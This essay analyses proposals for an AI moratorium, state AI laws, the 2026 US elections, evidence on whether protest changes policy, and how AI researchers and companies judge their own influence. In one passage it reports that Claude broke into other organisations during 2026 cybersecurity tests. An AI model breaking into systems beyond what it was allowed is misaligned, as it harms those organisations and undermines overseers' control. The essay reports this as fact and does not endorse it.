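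| Proposal | What it would limit | When the limit would end |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of general AI beyond GPT-4 | When developers can guarantee safety and there is strong democratic control, which may be never |
| MIRI draft treaty | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence, unmonitored chips | Perhaps after decades, once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree on the methods, and there are strong controls on misuse |
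| Plan A | The speed of progress | In steps, with superintelligence in about 2040 |
| Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI development, and superintelligence separately | The pause ends when a new federal agency has rules and a review process; the ban on superintelligence is permanent |

MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how long an agreement would last. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years but only a 21 percent chance of surviving thirty. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the last American-Russian treaty limiting nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and argues that governments should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two. MIRI's researchers reply, in effect, that alignment may take longer and that relying on AI to solve it is a gamble. If they are right, Plan A could reach its deadline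 before alignment is solved.

### The case against a moratorium

A country that signed a moratorium might hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures are careful guesses, because nobody has tried such a search.

Governments could also disagree about what their agreement bans. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* takes an example from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. The technique would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests that developers run before release. The essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such a dispute. MIRI's treaty would leave it to an executive council, but the council's first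 two members, the United States and China, could deadlock.

If a country openly broke MIRI's treaty, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to "other means at their disposal", which presumably include force. The threat might deter a small country, but it's hard to see anyone carrying it out against a nuclear power.

Other critics fear that a moratorium would concentrate power, since governments would track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison is persuasive if one company is likely to build superintelligence well before the rest. Someone who expects many people to have powerful AI, as Zuckerberg does, would see the moratorium as the greater danger.

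A halt would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year halt would result in 200 million more deaths, equal to 2.5 percent of the people alive today. To save more lives than were lost, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. A thirty-year halt would have to reduce it by more than 7.5 points. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should oppose either halt, while someone who puts it at 20 percent could support both. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller, and so would the medical uses of existing and specialised AI, which all these proposals try to protect.

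### From opinion to state law

According to the think tank CFR, 26 percent of American voters feel positively about AI and 46 percent feel negatively. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans supported a pause. A lack of public sympathy is therefore not what prevents a moratorium, though telling a pollster you support a pause takes much less commitment than choosing a candidate on the issue.

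California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was probably the closest that campaigners have come to a binding limit. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, it would have required developers to be able to shut the model down completely, and barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

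Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. In New York, the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. In December the newsletter Transformer wrote in a headline that she "guts" the act.

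The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe what the state laws now require of large developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
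| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws limits development. A company can comply with all three by publishing and following its safety framework, reporting serious incidents and allowing audits, and still train the most powerful model it can afford.

California probably passed SB 53 in 2025 only because the fight over SB 1047 had brought the subject to Governor Newsom's attention, and incident reports may give legislators better evidence for a stricter law. Public support got bills through the legislatures in California and New York, but the governor of each state then decided how strong the law would be, and removed or blocked the clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

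### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and campaign groups that favour AI regulation did well. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, while groups that want lighter rules spent $27.9 million. Two of the populist groups together targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The industry's groups lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

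However, many of those Republicans would have lost anyway in such a strong year for Democrats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more of them named other issues, such as the cost of living and government corruption. Politicians may still respond to the money and the poll, because legislators who fear losing their seats act before careful studies are available.

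Voters have won binding limits only on data centres. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, it could slow AI more than any of the state laws. But companies can build in another county or country, and many voters seem to have been worried about electricity bills rather than extinction. The measures also set no safety conditions, so they could end without AI being any safer.

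A national moratorium has to get past Congress and the president. Hashim wrote on the morning after the elections that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. Even with every Democrat in favour, they would have to win over 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

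Hashim expects Congress to pass mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models in early 2027, and thinks Trump could sign it. That would go well beyond the state laws, because the government could keep a model off the market by refusing approval, but it would still fall short of a moratorium. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that current staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, but that it faced long odds. Some safety campaigners were also reluctant. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". A new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

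### Does protest change policy?

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed a policy, because people protest most where opinion is already moving their way. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) used rainfall to address this problem for the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, but a wet day in April should not otherwise affect an election a year and a half later. The study therefore compared counties that had more than a tenth of an inch of rain that day with drier counties where rain had been equally likely.

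Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the rallies nationwide. Turnout was higher where it stayed dry, and in those places the local movement was stronger afterwards and the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 House elections was about one percentage point higher. Each extra protester brought the Republicans roughly 7 to 14 more votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

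On those figures, it would take about 360 to 710 extra protesters to produce 5,000 extra votes, enough to decide a close House race. This is among the best evidence that attending protests matters. But the Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands, and its rallies came early, when attendance could help found local groups. An AI protest may have neither advantage. The Tea Party also won many votes without getting its main demand. It failed to stop the health care law it hated most, which Congress passed in March 2010 and which is still in force.

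The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is closer to a campaign for an AI moratorium, because it called for two rival powers to stop together. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn the freeze passed in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Polls often showed support of around 70 percent.

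In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but it was not binding, and the Senate rejected a similar measure that October. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984 against a candidate who supported it, and the freeze never happened. Most people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other issues when they voted for president.

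The campaign may still have had an effect. Congress limited the number of new MX missiles, and in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit for the change in American policy. Others credit Gorbachev or Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons. The treaty probably depended on Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, which American campaigners had no control over. AI campaigners similarly depend on decisions in Beijing that they can hardly influence.

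### What governments have promised each other

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That week, Trump told the UN that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and once to "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement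 will work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) adds that no written statement from the talks included it.

Neither meeting committed anyone to slowing AI training. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. If so, the United States may be harder to persuade, since it would be giving up an advantage. The incident channel could still be useful if the two governments ever agreed on a limit, because they would need a way to discuss suspected violations.

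Nine governments, including those of France, Britain and Japan, signed the Paris Call on 9 November with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Its text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Developers also promise mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, but do not say when they would use them. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would have left out much of frontier AI development.

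### Where one more person could matter

The chance of a working moratorium is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing one, the president a 25 percent chance of signing it, China a 10 percent chance of agreeing to match it, and enforcement a 50 percent chance of working. The total is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.25 percent

Raising China's figure by 10 points would double the overall probability, while raising the figure for enforcement by 10 points would increase it by only a fifth. The same gain therefore helps most at the least likely step. But an engineer in San Francisco can do almost nothing to influence Xi, so she also has to consider which steps she can affect.

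Expert witnesses probably have the best opportunity to influence AI policy in early 2027. Congress seems likely to pass some law on frontier AI but has not settled what the law will say. California and New York passed their laws without the clause that would have allowed a model to be stopped. A researcher might affect whether the federal law limits anything at all if she can explain to a committee why a regulator needs the power to stop a model, and can define a dangerous model more precisely than the Sanders bill does. Few people know enough to do this, so she would be hard to replace. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht also argues that the best time to get AI policy passed is between the midterms and the next primaries.

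Polls already show majority support, so one more supporter adds little. She would matter more if she lived in a state or district whose Republican member of Congress is undecided, or if she attended the first meetings of a local group instead of an already large rally.

A donor could add to the $72.3 million that AI campaign groups spent on the elections, but might do more by funding verification. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the technology for monitoring data centres under a treaty would take one or two years to get ready. If governments wanted a deal after an accident, they would have to wait for that technology and might lose interest in the meantime. The equipment would go unused if governments never wanted a deal, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded to Axios that his audience is "probably not going to listen".

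## Do researchers and companies judge their own influence correctly?

When Kokotajlo says his audience probably won't listen, he is judging response efficacy, and he could be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough. To check such a judgement, we need to know what the person expected at the time and what the action then achieved. Hardly anyone has recorded their expectations, and the effects are hard to establish, as the open letters show. Nobody appears to have published a study that measures self-efficacy or response efficacy among AI researchers or the staff of frontier developers. The nearest evidence comes from interviews with people who signed one letter, surveys on related questions, and one company's review of its own plan.

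### What the pause letter's signers expected

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students emailed 143 early signers of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. They received 37 replies and interviewed 21 people (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anybody who signed had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter and signed it anyway. O'Callahan (2023) also wrote on his blog that confidence in a pause was not among his reasons for signing.

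The signers therefore had low response efficacy for the letter's stated request, but most had other goals. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with the side effects even if the moratorium failed. By that standard the signers judged their influence fairly well, since the letter drew publicity without bringing about a pause. Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought the companies probably had slowed down, though he admitted that it was impossible to know. Little evidence has emerged since to support him.

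The interviews took place a month or two after the letter appeared, when it was clear that it had attracted attention and that no company had paused, so some signers may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they had been. The sample also leaves out the 106 people who did not reply and everyone who refused to sign, including anyone who refused because they thought it pointless. Struckman and Kupiec asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but not whether their own signature would make a difference.

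### What researchers believe

Most surveys of AI researchers measure what worries them, which reveals little about what they think they can do about it. The results also depend heavily on the question. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam analysed 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, while 10.6 percent named malicious use and 8.8 percent misinformation. Yet in the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

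Both results can be true, because a researcher may think extinction deserves concern and still worry more about fake news. An engineer who has seen only the first figure will probably underestimate how many colleagues would sign a letter, while one who has seen only the second may expect far too many of them to risk their jobs.

The closest measurement of the two kinds of efficacy comes from the wider software industry. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys. The 123 who said their employer's software raised ethical issues answered further questions. About 25 percent said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem, which is a rough measure of low self-efficacy. About 27 percent said that sharing their views with senior colleagues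 rarely or never influenced the product, which is closer to response efficacy.

People who spoke up more often also reported more influence (a correlation of 0.585, where 1 is a perfect match). Speaking up may work, or people may keep talking when managers listen and give up when they don't. The practitioners reported their own impressions, which nobody compared with what happened to the products. Their most common complaints concerned privacy and access for disabled users. Persuading a manager to support screen readers solves the problem for that product, but a researcher who persuades her manager to delay a training run still has to worry about the company's rivals.

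*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires to study twelve decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Most felt able to bring about major changes in their organisations, and those with less power felt about as empowered as the rest. The sample is too small to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to treat feeling influential as evidence of influence. One respondent, the scientific director of a research institute, had considerable authority there but still feared that "we collectively race forward" towards AI nobody can control.

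The evidence from inside the frontier developers is only suggestive. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the EA Forum, draws on interviews with current and former insiders but gives no percentages. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's system for reporting concerns, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for the protection of AI employees, has invited staff at six developers to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, and plans to publish a report.

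A better study could build on existing questionnaire items. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) lists items that separate the two beliefs. One asks people whether they can effectively voice their views on ethical practice, and another asks whether institutions would properly address a report. Researchers could ask staff at OpenAI or Anthropic both questions, then return a year later to find out what happened to the concerns those people had raised.

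### What moves the public

There is more experimental evidence about the public. Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, described on the EA Forum an experiment in which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about catastrophic risk from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

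The frightening article most increased both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause. It raised the share of people who rated existential risk from AI as extremely high from 2 to 9 percent. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance.

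Participants in this experiment rated how effective they thought regulation would be, which is a form of response efficacy. That belief helped to explain why the hopeful article did so well on regulation despite frightening people less. But participants were rating what a government agency could do, not what they could do themselves. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She used only one article for each mood, so some other difference between the texts could have produced the results.

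The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to communicate AI risk, reached a more discouraging conclusion about extinction messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest.

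Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Their test can't show whether any of these explanations is right. It also didn't measure perceived control or efficacy, so people may have passed over the extinction messages because they saw nothing they could do. The method only ranks messages against each other, so an extinction message could come last and still affect people, as the frightening article did in Johanna's experiment.

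The test is also more than a year old. Since then, Coxon's warning has drawn over 100 million views and a rush of proposals in Congress. This is attention rather than lasting mobilisation, but it makes it harder to claim without qualification that extinction messages fail.

*End of world beliefs are common*, a 2026 study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, measured perceived personal control over the end of the world. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies and then gave it to 1,409 American adults. It covers how soon people expect the world to end, whether humans or a divine power will cause it, whether the end will be good or bad, and how much influence they personally have over it. Each participant also read about one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI, and said how severe it was and whether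 they would support extreme measures against it.

Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that nearly a third of the Americans surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime. These people rated global risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support such action. Petrova gives no separate result for personal control, but Billet said in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe their own actions matter and that a utopia will follow.

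Several AI executives believe that they personally can make the technology safe and that it will bring enormous benefits. If Billet's finding applies to them, feeling influential might make them more comfortable with the danger rather than more determined to reduce it. This is speculation, because the study did not sample AI executives and a survey of this kind cannot show causation.

UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* quotes Billet as saying that dread of a climate apocalypse weakens young people's motivation to act. But in his own survey, people who thought the end was near supported more action. None of these three studies recorded whether anyone later acted, such as by signing a petition or calling a legislator.

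### Anthropic grades its own plan

Companies seldom publish what they expected their actions to achieve, but Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced its scaling policy and assessed whether the 2023 version had done what it hoped. It reported that the policy had pushed Anthropic's staff to build stronger safeguards, that the stricter protections required for more capable models had proved feasible, and that rivals had adopted similar frameworks. It also acknowledged that the policy's thresholds had created little agreement about the risks and that the federal government had moved slowly.

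The two claims about safeguards are believable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections against chemical and biological weapons, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. The policy required such protections for models above a certain level, and Anthropic applied them before it was sure that its model had reached that level. But OpenAI introduced comparable safeguards for one of its products two months later, so Anthropic might have built something similar without the policy. The safeguards also covered only some dangers, and did not stop Claude from breaking into other organisations during the cybersecurity tests of 2026.

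The dates only partly support the claim about rivals. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published a first version three months later, in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took eight months, until May 2024. Governments were also pressing companies for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit.

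Anthropic probably made it easier for other companies to write safety policies by giving them a model to copy, and California and New York later required such policies by law. This influence was real, but it affected what companies wrote more than what they did. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy already had a similar clause, so companies can copy the exceptions in each other's policies as well as the commitments.

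Outside evidence supports Anthropic's admission that its thresholds did not produce agreement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in summer 2025. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the interviewees were split on whether to set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its tests of biological knowledge.

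However, 25 of the 182 people invited volunteered, and some of them had already published on the subject, so the share who are worried is probably lower across the whole field.

The grade for government action was accurate in February but is now somewhat out of date. By December, Washington had signed a voluntary accord with six companies and begun to argue seriously about binding tests. The Hugging Face break-in, an accident at a competitor, seems to have contributed much more to this than Anthropic's thresholds did.

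A company that grades itself is tempted to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures. Anthropic attributes its successes to its policy and its disappointments mostly to the immature science of testing and the political climate. Outside evidence suggests this is roughly right, though it gives the frameworks too much credit. But admitting the disappointments was also convenient, because Anthropic was withdrawing its promise to stop unilaterally in the same announcement, and there is less reason to keep that promise if thresholds cannot persuade anyone and government will not act.

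### Why people overestimate their influence

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described what she called the illusion of control. In her experiment, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar, and some chose their ticket while others were assigned one. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket does not improve its odds. People who run an AI company constantly make choices, many of which matter a great deal to the company, and they could easily assume that these choices matter as much to how AI turns out.

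A company may also believe too readily that it is the most careful one in the race. In a 1981 survey, 88 percent of a group of American students thought they were safer drivers than the group's median driver. Staff at an AI company see their own precautions every day and learn of a rival's mainly when something goes wrong. If five companies each think they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. The belief is also attractive because it lets a company see staying in the lead as a public service.

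A company that overrates its own caution could refuse a pause that it ought to try. In the earlier example of two companies, pausing alone made sense only if the rival was more than 44 percent likely to follow, but the required chance of that fell to 11 percent if the two were almost equally careful.

### Why people underestimate it

Psychologists call giving up after bad experiences "learned helplessness". In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the animals could not stop. Most of these dogs later did not try to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a low barrier. Similarly, an engineer who has raised two concerns and heard nothing back may not raise a third, even after her company has hired a manager who would listen. Frontier developers make this worse by publishing no figures on what happens to internal reports, so an employee who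 wrongly thinks that reports lead to no action has no way to learn otherwise.

People also misjudge what their colleagues think. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about the community's. The researchers guessed well which lines of research others found promising. But they wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years and saw safety research and more capable AI as incompatible goals. Most respondents doubted that the field was on track to solve alignment, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. These percentages may not hold more widely, because Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through one website. Such misjudgments are probably more common in companies where people avoid the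 subject.

Suppose an engineer in a team of ten will question a training run only if at least two of her nine colleagues would back her. If she thinks each of them has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, she puts the chance of enough support at 23 percent. If the true figure for each is 40 percent, the chance is 93 percent. She stays silent even though enough of her colleagues would probably have backed her, and her silence leads them to underestimate support too. The blogger thezvi took the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as strong evidence that support inside the companies was greater than people had thought.

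Companies may most often underestimate their influence by treating "we cannot stop alone" as a reason to try nothing. Even if a company cannot stop alone, it can still publish alarming test results, let in outside evaluators, or offer to stop on terms that rivals could accept. In September 2026 Amodei made an offer of this kind, and OpenAI matched the part about evaluators the same day. This does not prove that an earlier offer would have worked, because the political climate had changed since February, but a company cannot find out without making an offer.

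The same leaders may also overestimate their influence in one argument and underestimate it in the next. A company might say that it must stay at the frontier because rivals copy its safety practices, but that it should not pause because no rival would follow. Both could be true, because a filter for dangerous questions costs a competitor much less than a halt in training. But the company should then expect rivals to stop copying it once safety becomes expensive, and should not claim more influence than that when it argues for staying at the frontier.

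### How to check a claim of influence

A claim of influence is easier to test if the person making it writes down beforehand what should change and by when, what else could cause the same change, and what would count as failure.

| Action | What should change, and by when | Rival cause | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reports that her team skipped a safety test | The team runs the test before the model's release | The test was already on the schedule | The company releases the model untested |
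| A researcher resigns and publishes evidence | A legislator uses it in a hearing or a bill within six months | The legislator's staff were already drafting the bill | Press coverage and nothing else |
| A company delays training, hoping that rivals will too | Another frontier developer announces a delay within three months | The rival has run short of chips or had its own accident | Every rival keeps to its schedule |

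A deadline keeps people from waiting indefinitely for an effect, and a written definition of failure keeps them from later settling for "starting a conversation". A signer of the pause letter whose written goal in March 2023 was "press coverage within a month" could fairly have claimed success, but one who wrote "a pause by September" would have had to admit failure.

Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Its new policy requires it to publish safety goals, openly grade its progress, and send some of its risk reports to outside reviewers without major conflicts of interest. But its example goals are things it will do itself, such as improving its information security or publishing proposals for regulation. It could add forecasts about what others will do, such as how many rivals will adopt a particular safeguard by a given date.

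A company that says it would stop in an emergency needs a different check, because the emergency may never come. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes asking who inside the organisation can stop a system, rather than just recommend that someone else stop it. It also proposes asking what would trigger the decision, whether it would hold if competitors carried on, and which named person would be accountable for ignoring a warning. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but in that statement he doesn't answer any of these questions in detail.

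Even a well-designed check settles little on its first use. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its delays influence rivals. If they do, a rival will announce a delay within three months with a probability of 30 percent, and if they don't, 20 percent. When a rival does announce one, the company's estimate should rise only to

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 60 percent

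and if no rival does, it should fall to about 47 percent. Companies will not delay training often enough to learn much this way. An employee can learn faster, because she might raise ten specific concerns in two years. If she writes down each time what she expects to happen, she will find out whether her managers act on one in ten or on six, and whether she had guessed too high or too low.
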